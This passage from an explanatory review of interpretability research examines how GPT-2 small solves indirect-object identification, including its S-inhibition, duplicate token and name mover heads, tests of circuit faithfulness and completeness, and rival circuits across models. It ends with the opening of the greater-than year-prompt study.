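where $\lambda$ is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 when it favours the other answer. The first term is what the later component contributes regardless of the signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the signal changes that contribution. A backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise, whereas this equation gives a straight line.

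Most of their evidence comes from four larger models that classified statements as true or false. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved against the signal. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ explained 65–91% of the variation at held-out values, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the pattern, and all seven moved against the signal.

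This can be consistent with the description of the backups as dormant, although the two appear to conflict. Suppose a head has an own contribution of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −0.5. In the untouched model it contributes nothing, so it would seem irrelevant if it alone were knocked out. It contributes 0.25 when the name movers' signal is halved and 0.5 when the signal is removed, although the head itself has not changed. That would explain why the backups are so hard to find in an intact model. However, three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the line, so some of the compensation may work in another way.

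## How the model marks the repeated name

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on where they attend. The second step of the three-step rule drops every name that occurs more than once. If GPT-2 small follows that rule, some part of the model should detect that "John" has occurred twice, and some part should use this result to direct the name movers' attention away from "John".

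The name movers' keys at the first "Mary" and the first "John" can't encode which name will be repeated, because the second "John" comes later in the text. That information must therefore enter the name movers' queries at the last token, which is where Wang and colleagues looked for it.

### From the last token back to the second "John"

Wang and colleagues path-patched from each head to the name movers' queries, using activity from prompts with three different names. Patching each of four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, caused a significant drop in the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.

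These heads act at the last token, where they give an average of 0.51 of their attention to S2, the second "John". They don't attend directly to S1, the first "John", so any information they carry about S1's position must already be in the vector at S2. The next round of path patching found four heads that put it there.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate token heads, attend from S2 back to S1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend from S2 to the token after S1. They can find that token only if its vector contains information about the token before it, which the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, supply.

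On the example prompt, the whole chain runs as follows:

1. At "went", the previous token heads add information that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads attend to "went". Both write information about the earlier mention into the vector at S2.
3. At the last token, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information.
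4. The information enters the name movers' queries, so these heads attend to "Mary" rather than the first "John" and copy "Mary".

Wang and colleagues also ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that earlier occurrence, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 were the top two for attending to the previous token. So the model contains the detector the rule predicted, but it detects repeated tokens in general, not just repeated names.

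Knocking out groups of heads within the circuit shows how much each group matters. With everything outside the circuit held at its average activity, the intact circuit had a logit difference of 2.62 in one set of tests. This fell to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous token heads. The duplicate token and induction groups here together include three heads with less clear attention patterns, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Removing either of these two groups eliminates most of the logit difference, so neither is sufficient on its own.

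In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" has occurred before and as a pointer to where. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is implemented. Neither the model's answers nor the three-step rule gave any reason to expect this use of induction heads. They were known for continuing repeated text, and at the second "John" they would usually promote "went" as the next word, which does not help the model choose a name five tokens later.

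Wang and colleagues also left out some checks of the heads' weights for lack of time. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which breaks weight matrices into simpler components, supplies some of this evidence. It identifies a component of head 3.0 that writes a "duplicate name" signal. It also finds that removing a few components from head 4.11 suppresses the head's attention to the previous token. These results support the roles that they assigned to the two heads, but don't explain how the induction heads' output becomes a pointer.

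Another model can detect the repeated name differently. Tigges and colleagues found S-inhibition heads that use both token and position information in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuit in the smallest of these models has no duplicate token heads, so induction heads are its only known source of information about the repetition.

### The name or its place

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in at least two ways. They could carry a token signal ("avoid John") or a position signal ("avoid the second of the two names"). In the example prompt, both lead to "Mary". More prompts of this kind don't help, because both signals always exclude the same name. To separate them, a researcher has to take the S-inhibition heads' output from one prompt and insert it while the model processes another.

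Wang and colleagues made three changes to the original prompts. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work like this:

- Random names: other names replace Mary and John, in the same places. The position signal stays the same, but the token signal no longer refers to either original name.
- Swapped positions: the opening becomes "When John and Mary", and John still gives the drink. The token signal stays the same, but the repeated name now comes first, so the position signal is inverted.
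- Swapped roles: the opening stays the same, but Mary gives the drink. The repeated name is now "Mary", which comes first, so both signals are inverted.

Combining these changes gives six versions, including the unchanged prompt. For each version, the researchers saved the four S-inhibition heads' outputs and patched them into a run on the original prompt. They recomputed everything after the patch because the name movers, backups and negative name movers affect one another.

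The table shows the resulting logit differences, averaged over many prompts. Positive values favour the original recipient, Mary in the example. The random names are illustrative.

| Prompt that supplied the signal | Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John" | Original (1) | Original (1) | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| "Alice and Tom … Tom" | Original (1) | Random (0) | 2.45 | 2.31 |
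| "John and Mary … Mary" | Original (1) | Inverted (−1) | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| "John and Mary … John" | Inverted (−1) | Original (1) | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| "Tom and Alice … Tom" | Inverted (−1) | Random (0) | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | Inverted (−1) | Inverted (−1) | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The fitted values come from a formula that adds the two effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

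Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ and $S_{\text{tok}}$ are the numbers in brackets in the table.

When the signal comes from "John and Mary … Mary", the repeated name is second, as in the original, so $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1. The repeated name is now "Mary", so $S_{\text{tok}}$ is −1. The formula gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32, and the measured value was 1.77. The model still favours "Mary", even though the token signal steers the name movers away from that name.

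When the signal comes from "John and Mary … John", the token signal is correct but the position signal is wrong. The formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value is −0.99. The model now prefers "John", even though the token signal correctly marks it as the name to avoid, because the position signal outweighs the token signal when the two conflict.

This refines the middle step of the rule. "Drop John" describes the token signal well, but most of the effect comes from a signal that marks a position in the sentence, regardless of which name is there.

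Wang and colleagues put the formula's average error at 7% of the baseline logit difference. Every measured value is above the fitted one, by 0.28 on average, and adding 0.28 to the formula would reduce the average error to about 0.1. This constant could reflect a small preference for the recipient that doesn't pass through the S-inhibition heads. It is small compared with the swing from 3.55 to −3.16. That swing shows that the output of four heads is enough to reverse the model's choice almost completely.

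Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on a new set of prompts without the random-name versions. Their fit was 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × token. Position again had more than twice the weight of token, but the constant fell almost to zero, so the leftover preference may be specific to the original prompts.

They also tried to assign each signal to particular heads. They found that heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 best matched the position signal, and they assigned the token signal to head 8.10. But head 7.9, one of the position heads, matched the token signal on its own about as well as 8.10 did (a mean squared error of 2.80, against 2.82). Selecting directions within the heads' outputs worked better than assigning whole heads, with errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for token.

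A mean squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of 1.4 logits. This is about the same as the standard deviation between prompts in the original study, which was 40% of 3.56, or about 1.4. The formula therefore summarizes averages well but predicts the result for any single prompt poorly.

### Where the two signals come from

Wang and colleagues used the same altered prompts to trace the position signal back to S2. They patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from prompts where the repeated name had changed places. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the names changed but the places stayed the same, the drop was less than 8% as large.

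The detectors supply the position signal but almost none of the token signal. The token signal probably comes directly from S2, since the S-inhibition heads attend to that position and its vector already contains the name "John".

If so, the circuit mixes the two rules that give the same answer on the original prompts. The position signal depends on detecting a repetition, as does the rule of picking the name that occurs once. A token signal taken directly from S2 would steer the name movers away from the last person mentioned, whether or not that name was repeated. This is close to the rule of picking the name that is not the last subject.

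This isn't certain, because repetition could also affect how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 raise the logit difference through the S-inhibition heads' keys at S2, and all three attend to the first mention of the name or the token after it. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads amplify the position signal, but they listed the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns among the parts of the circuit they did not understand.

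### What "position" means

A position signal could encode absolute position, counted from the start of the text, or the distance between two tokens. To test which, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening, where every name came later but S1 and S2 were the same distance apart. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it. This suggests that absolute position doesn't matter, and Wang and colleagues expected most of the signal to be the relative position of S1 and S2.

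The distance between the two mentions of the repeated name would be enough to solve the task. In the example, the mentions of "John" are six tokens apart when his name comes second and eight when it comes first. Adding words at the start leaves this distance, the order of the names and the "and" between them unchanged, so the test can't show which of these the model uses.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the "and" matters most. They broke the output of attention layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5, into separate features and switched them off one at a time. Three features stood out because switching off each one lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2. Two were active on a repeated token that had earlier come before "and", and the third on one that had come after it.

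To test this reading without relying on the autoencoder, they patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 from two kinds of altered prompt:

- One kind had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between S1 and S2. This changed the names, their absolute positions and the distance between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero.
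- The other kind changed only "and" to "alongside". The model retained 43%.

The result for the first kind shows that the distance between S1 and S2 is not the main signal. The result for the second kind is evidence against a signal that simply means "second name", because the repeated name is still second after "alongside". But the signal depends only partly on "and". With five other replacements, the model retained between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"), and a similar feature in layer 3 was also active when the earlier mention came before "or". The signal may therefore reflect a name's place in a joined pair, which "and" marks most clearly.

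The induction heads' attention suggests how such a signal could arise without counting. The token after the first "John" is "and" if the prompt begins "When John and Mary", but "went" if it begins "When Mary and John". An induction head at S2 therefore draws on a different word in each case, and later heads could use that difference to identify which name was repeated. This would also help explain why the model uses induction heads here, though neither study tested it directly.

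Kissane and colleagues also found that the name "S-inhibition" is only partly accurate. They studied how one route, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, affected attention to the name after "and". The signal lowered that name's attention score when the name was the giver's, as expected, but raised the score when it was the recipient's. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in these scores. Because a head's attention weights add up to one, suppressing the wrong name and promoting the right one both shift attention towards "Mary", so the name movers' attention weights alone can't show which happened.

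### A pointer without a name

If the position signal marks a place rather than a name, it should work even when it doesn't come from a prompt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested this by splitting each S-inhibition head's weights into components that can each write along only one line in the model's vector space. In each head, one or two components connected much more strongly to name mover 9.9 than the rest did.

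Researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with vectors along the line of its strongest component. Moving in one direction along this line made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving in the other made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The inserted vectors came from the weights, so they contained no information about Mary, John or the prompt.

These one-dimensional signals account for much of the effect. When Merullo and colleagues swapped them between closely matched prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. The swap usually brought the two names close to a tie. Wang and colleagues' experiment changed the heads' entire outputs, and the model favoured the giver in every version with an inverted position signal.

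The weights also supported the link to the duplicate token heads. Two components of head 3.0 connected far more strongly to the S-inhibition heads than its other components did.

Merullo and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads also operate on ordinary web text, and are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. For example, the heads attend from a comma to items already mentioned. The researchers then built a task in which the prompt lists several objects, lists all but one of them again, and the model has to supply the missing one. They raised GPT-2 small's accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86% by setting the signals of three S-inhibition components to suit the position of the right answer. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four.

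These inhibition heads depend on information about which word to suppress, which in IOI comes from the repetition of a name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studied a task in which the model has to give the colour of an object described in the prompt. An inhibition head attended to the colour words, although none of them was repeated. It spread its signal over right and wrong answers alike, so it had no useful effect on the prediction.

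### Why the first knockouts seemed harmless

Wang and colleagues initially underestimated the detectors. In an early version of the work, they knocked out heads using averages over IOI prompts built from the same template. Knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads this way had little effect, which suggested that the circuit barely needed them.

Those averages no longer showed which name occurred twice, but they still reflected that one did, because averaging removes only information about properties that vary among the averaged prompts.

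The average can also preserve the position signal. If all the prompts in it put the repeated name second, the averaged output still marks the second name. The six-way experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With the position signal intact and random names, the logit difference was 2.45, or 69% of the baseline, so a knockout that removes only the names leaves most of the mechanism working.

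The researchers then repeated this kind of knockout with averages over the three-name prompts, which they called ABC prompts, and found that the circuit depended heavily on its detectors.

ABC prompts remove the token and position signals together, so they can show that the S-inhibition heads matter but not what information those heads carry. Wang and colleagues needed the random names, swapped positions and swapped roles to find that out. None of these sets includes a prompt that repeats both names, so the analysis did not determine what the S-inhibition heads do when there are two repeated names to avoid.

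## Testing the indirect-object account on new prompts and models

Prompts that repeat both names, such as "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", test the IOI account on inputs that nobody used to find the circuit. If the model followed the three-step rule literally and then guessed between the names, it would choose the giver about half the time. If it only avoided the subject of the last clause, the extra sentence would make no difference.

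Judging by the circuit, the result should fall somewhere in between. The duplicate token and induction heads should mark the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", so how much performance drops depends on which of these marks the S-inhibition heads copy to the last token.

### Repeating the recipient's name

Wang and colleagues added a neutral sentence naming the recipient to their templates, choosing from five such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired". GPT-2 small ranked the giver above the recipient in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals, and the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. In control prompts, the added sentence named the giver instead, so the giver's name occurred three times. The logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the model ranked the giver above the recipient only 0.4% of the time.

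The control shows that adding a sentence does no harm in itself. The harmful sentences both repeat Mary's name and make her the subject, so it is unclear which of these causes the harm.

The effect went in the predicted direction, but the literal rule was wrong about its size, since a logit difference of 1.23 still makes the recipient more than three times as probable as the giver. Finding these prompts did not require the circuit. One of the researchers thought of them in about an hour, and anyone who had written down the three-step rule might have thought of them too. The result is therefore evidence that the model uses repetition, but weak evidence for the particular heads in the circuit.

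*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on two similar variants, with 200 prompts each. DoubleIO mentions the recipient twice. TripleIO mentions the recipient three times and the giver twice, so a model that avoided the most repeated name would answer "John". GPT-2 small preferred "Mary" on average in both variants.

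An experiment posted on a forum in August 2026 repeated the indirect object's name in a place name, without referring to the person again, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Each prompt had a matched control with a neutral place name, such as "Cedar Park". Across 128 pairs, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt.

| Experiment | Added mention of the recipient | Fall in mean logit difference |
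|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "Mary was tired." | 2.32 |
| Nainani and colleagues, DoubleIO | "Mary was happy." | 1.37 |
| Nainani and colleagues, TripleIO | "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." | 2.26 |
| Place names, August 2026 | "Mary Park" | 0.23 |

The first two rows come from nearly the same test, but their results differ by almost a full logit. They used different templates and added sentences, so the wording alone seems to matter a lot, and no single number describes how much a repeated recipient hurts the model's performance.

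The place-name result is harder to explain by wording, because the duplicate token heads did respond to the second "Mary". From there, they put 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary", compared with almost none in the controls. But most of the S-inhibition heads' attention stayed on the second "John". One head's attention did not shift at all, and two heads shifted partway towards the second "Mary" but still attended more to "John".

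In the DoubleIO prompts, by contrast, S-inhibition head 8.6 attended about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mostly to "John", which may be why the model still usually answered correctly. Wang and colleagues had also noticed S-inhibition heads attending to the second mention of the recipient. All three experiments fit the idea that a repeated name hurts the model's performance only to the extent that the S-inhibition heads attend to the repetition.

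The S-inhibition heads may attend less to the "Mary" in "Mary Park" because it follows "went to", which makes a place more likely than a person who is about to act. The word "Park" can't be the reason, since it comes later and the model's vector at "Mary" can't reflect it. In the other experiments the second "Mary" opens a clause, as the second "John" does, so the heads may favour repeated names in the subject position. This is a guess, since the August experiment measured attention but did not patch anything. Prompts that repeat the name as an object, such as "The news surprised Mary", would help to test it.

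GPT-2 small generally marks repeated names, but it mainly avoids predicting the one that its S-inhibition heads attend to, which is usually the subject of the last clause. The rule "drop every name that occurs more than once" is therefore too broad to describe the model.

### When the circuit does better than the model

Nainani and colleagues also ran the published circuit on the new prompts, with the rest of the model held at its average activity. On ordinary IOI prompts the circuit scored 3.12, close to the full model's 3.48. It outscored the full model on DoubleIO prompts, 2.72 to 2.12, and by much more on TripleIO prompts, 3.17 to 1.23.

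The circuit thus did the task better than the whole model, on prompts where the rule it supposedly implements gives no answer or the wrong one. The researchers traced this to the test and called it "S2 hacking". The published circuit includes the duplicate detectors only at S2, the second "John". The same heads' output at the second "Mary" counts as outside the circuit, so the test replaces it with an average, which removes the distraction the prompts were designed to add. The S-inhibition heads then receive a clear signal about "John" and almost none about "Mary", and they direct the name movers to the right answer.

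The effect was clearest in duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model these heads treat the two repeated names about equally, but inside the isolated circuit they favour "John".

Nainani and colleagues then restored ten connections that let the detectors respond to the second "Mary". The circuit's score on DoubleIO prompts fell to 1.62, 77% of the model's score. With twenty restored connections, the TripleIO score fell to 0.97, 79% of the model's. They also repeated the search for important heads and found no need to add any to the original 26. The heads kept their roles on the new prompts, but the published list of connections left out some that these prompts required.

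The order of the names also matters, although the rule does not depend on it. The model does better on DoubleIO prompts when the recipient comes first. One likely cause is previous token head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name appears first.

### Checks of the whole circuit

Even on the original prompts, how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance depends on the test. Wang and colleagues first measured this match, which they call faithfulness, by knocking out everything outside the circuit's 26 heads except the MLPs. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. In the group knockouts described earlier, the same circuit had a logit difference of 2.62, or 74%, before any group was removed.

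The MLPs stayed on throughout. Knocking out all of them except the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the model preferred the giver. The 87% therefore reflects the attention heads working together with the MLPs, and the study did not determine what the MLPs contribute.

Faithfulness can also miss whole mechanisms. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either one is enough. An explanation that found only one would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Let $F$ be the mean logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads from the circuit. The incompleteness score is

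$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

This score compares the circuit with the model after removing the same set of heads, $K$, from both. In the example with two circuits, removing the one included in the explanation leaves no heads in the explanation, but the model can still perform the task using the other. A complete circuit should have a low score for every possible $K$.

There are too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave low scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the score found sets with scores up to 3.09, which is nearly the model's entire logit difference. The highest-scoring sets mixed heads from several classes (one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head), so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

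A simpler circuit shows why the extra test was worthwhile. It had 13 heads and left out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so it would have been the better explanation judged by faithfulness alone. Random and class-based knockouts showed that it was incomplete, but under the more aggressive search the two circuits did about equally badly.

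A researcher who worked on the study later tried causal scrubbing, a stricter test developed at Redwood. In this test, the experimenter specifies what information each part of an explanation uses, then replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other prompts. The scrubbed model kept about 50% of the logit difference when information could pass through any MLP along the circuit's routes, and 22% when the circuit included only the direct interactions between heads. In both runs the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so the scrubbed model probably chose the wrong name on many prompts.

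These lower figures don't contradict the 87%, because an average removes information about particular names, whereas activity from another prompt introduces possibly misleading information. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap when they changed only the replacement method. The circuit's normalised score was 0.956 with averages, 0.906 with constants learned for the purpose and 0.644 with activity from individual three-name prompts.

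They also looked for what the circuit needs to reproduce the model's mistakes. Adding back 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Biasing the original circuit towards the giver instead, by an amount that gave the same agreement on correct answers, reproduced 20.4% of the errors.

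Some of the added heads bring in information about the object being given. Zhang and colleagues made these heads supply information from a prompt with "snack" in place of the original object, while the circuit still processed the original prompt. This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, and much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads. The object has no role in the three-step rule, but it can evidently change which name the circuit predicts when the choice between the two is close.

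### The same task in other models

A mechanism found in one trained model could be an accident of its training. Tigges and colleagues tested this by tracking how the Pythia models performed several tasks, including IOI and greater-than, over 300 billion tokens of training. They compared performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

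Attention heads with the known roles emerged at about the same point in training across model sizes. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Greater-than ability appeared immediately after induction heads, which emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence (such as "12" after "11"), appeared at a similar time. Their successor behaviour later weakened but greater-than performance did not, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the task depends on them.

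Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance remained stable.

The researchers used path patching to measure each step of the IOI circuit and check whether the procedure had changed along with the heads. For example, they divided the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers by the effect of all the earlier heads that could influence the name movers. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios were generally above 50% and stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. The researchers did not run this test for greater-than, so the evidence that a procedure stays the same when its heads change comes from IOI.

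This is good evidence that the models have similar circuits, although the method was biased towards finding similarity because it counted a head only if it scored above a threshold on a test for an already known role. The models also share an architecture and training data, yet they still differ in some details. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacks duplicate token heads. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which belongs to a different model family, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

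The labels given to heads can be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent re-examine heads from published circuits. Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 of the same Pythia model a previous token head, but the agent did not consistently find the expected pattern. In a follow-up on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head could still play that role on IOI prompts, but it does so less regularly elsewhere than its name suggests.

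A model trained only on this task can learn a very different solution. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced IOI to strings such as "John Mary John", where the correct answer is "Mary". The strings used a set of six names and no other words. A model with one layer and one attention head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. With two heads in that layer, the model answered perfectly.

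Adhikari found that one head mainly added the two names' scores, while the other mainly contributed the correct name minus the incorrect one. When the two outputs are summed, the incorrect name cancels:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

This model has only one layer, so neither head can use the other's output, and the model can't implement GPT-2's chain of detectors, S-inhibition heads and name movers. It could do the task without detecting a repetition, by adding the scores of the two opening names and subtracting the score of the name mentioned last.

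A second model had two layers with one head each, and it did depend on passing information between the layers. Accuracy fell to almost nothing when Adhikari removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries. Adhikari suggested that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complicated than a task requires because the same parts have to serve many tasks. The toy result is compatible with that suggestion, but it is a limited test of the model's solution because every training batch contained all 60 possible strings, leaving none unseen.

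### Rival circuits in the same model

Different models can evidently solve IOI in different ways. GPT-2 small may also contain many circuits that fit equally well, which would be a bigger problem for the original study. Méloux and colleagues had shown that this happens in tiny networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in GPT-2 by searching for a sparse set of connections that could do the task, then searching again with a penalty for overlap with the first set.

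Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289, that were each enough for the model to rank the recipient above the giver on every prompt with all other connections set to zero. The sets shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every result. They concluded that a discovered circuit is one of many valid realisations and that researchers should stop treating it as *the* mechanism.

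The overlap is small, but not quite what chance would give. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46 connections, and 20 random selections would almost certainly share none. When Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest useful part of this common core, they found a chain of three connections that still got 86.7% of prompts right. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output.

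Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which normally lower the right answer's score. It probably succeeds here because the chain supplies only the head's values. Its queries and keys therefore contain no information about the prompt, so it should attend to all positions about equally. It then lowers the score of every name in the prompt, and it lowers the score of "John" twice because "John" occurs twice.

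If this is right, the chain does little more than count names. It would rank neither name clearly above the other on DoubleIO prompts and would predict "John" on TripleIO prompts, whereas the full model ranks "Mary" higher on both. New prompts can therefore distinguish between circuits that fit the old prompts equally well.

The disagreement depends largely on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with unused connections set to zero, and many different subgraphs can give one name a higher score than another. In a separate comparison, they used Edge Pruning, a search method that replaces the activity on unused connections instead of setting it to zero. When the search aimed only at getting the task right, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was higher,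 at 34%, but the search still did not settle on a single circuit.

Chen and colleagues also argued that the alternative circuits are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their experiments show that each set of connections can do the task alone, but not how much each one contributes to the intact model's answer.

Part of the variety may come from the prompts. Searches that could not use the three-connection chain found no circuit that reached 80% accuracy on prompts mixing the two name orders, but they found accurate circuits for each order separately. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* likewise reports that GPT-2 uses different circuits for the two orders, and that name mover 9.9 responds to different incoming signals in each.

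Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made broader changes to the prompts, such as adding a third person, switching to the passive voice or replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. In GPT-2 small, the circuits worked in only one direction for six of the seven pairs they compared, and in neither direction for the seventh. Across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the circuits worked in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs.

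This looks less favourable than the result of Nainani and colleagues, who found that their prompt variants used all the original heads. But their variants kept the original sentence pattern and only added mentions of one name, and the same heads can be used even when the connections between them change. Rai and colleagues also showed that mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset can yield a single circuit that scores well on both. A high score on a varied set of IOI prompts could therefore reflect several mechanisms, each handling some of the prompts.

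## What GPT-2's answers to year prompts implied

Hanna and colleagues began the greater-than study with GPT-2's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues later explained that researchers cannot understand a model's mechanism for a task without first understanding its behaviour on that task. Hanna and colleagues expected such a small model to struggle with most mathematics, so they chose one simple operation and put it in a sentence that could occur in ordinary text: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

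### The prompts and the usable years

The noun came from a list of 120 words for things that can last, such as "dynasty", "siege" and "pilgrimage". The choice of years was more restricted, because GPT-2's tokenizer gives common strings a token of their own and breaks up rarer ones. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) shows that every year from 1930 to 2020 is a single token, while less common numbers are split with little consistency. For example, 2249 is split into "2" and "249", 2250 into "22" and "50", and 2251 into "225" and "1".

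After a prompt ending in "17", GPT-2's probability for "00" would show little about how it handles a round year such as 1700. In ordinary text, "1700" is always one token, so the model is never trained on "17" followed by "00" as a year.

Hanna and colleagues used start years beginning with 11 to 17 and left out all single-token years. They also left out start years ending in 99, which have no valid answer within the century, and those ending in 01, which have no properly tokenised wrong answer. YY therefore runs from 02 to 98, which gives 97 endings in each of seven centuries, or 679 start years. The paper reports 768 valid years, but the version of the dataset that Hanna later released on Hugging Face, *greater than*, contains 679.

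Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave the task to three newer models with about a billion active parameters each and again had to exclude the 1900s, because all three tokenisers merge those years into single tokens.

### The map of answers

Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts. For each start year YY, they averaged the probability of each two-digit answer over about 100 prompts with different nouns and centuries. They plotted the averages in a grid, with a row for each start year and a column for each possible end year.

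The probability GPT-2 gives to an answer rises sharply just after the start year, whatever that year is. When YY is 41, the model gives little probability to answers up to 41 and much more to those from 42 onwards. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, although all later years are still valid.

They suggested that this decline reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last in the training text. That is plausible, but the grid can't confirm it because each row averages over all the nouns. If GPT-2 predicts a longer duration for a dynasty than for a siege, the grid doesn't show it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later analysis of the same task by the interpretability company Goodfire, still listed the effect of the noun as a question for future work.

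The moving edge rules out two simple explanations. A model that always predicted a late year, such as 99, would have no edge that moved with YY. A model that only continued repeated text would predict "32" in the example, because "32" followed "17" the first time, but the end year has to be later than the start year.

Models may make this copying mistake early in training. Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia models on the same task and measured how often the models gave valid years more total probability than invalid ones. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model did so on 32.0% of prompts, the 1-billion-parameter model on 26.7%, and the 410-million-parameter model on 55.3%. Repeating the start year would produce low scores like the first two, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test that explanation for year prompts.

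### Two measures

To compare the model before and after an intervention, Hanna and colleagues needed to reduce each row of the grid to a number. They defined two measures, where $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit answer $y$:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>YY} p_y - \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

The probability difference ranges from −1, when all the probability is on invalid years, to 1, when it is all on valid years. A logit difference would not suit a task with many valid answers, though Tigges and colleagues noted that logits may be better for detecting components that work against the right answer.

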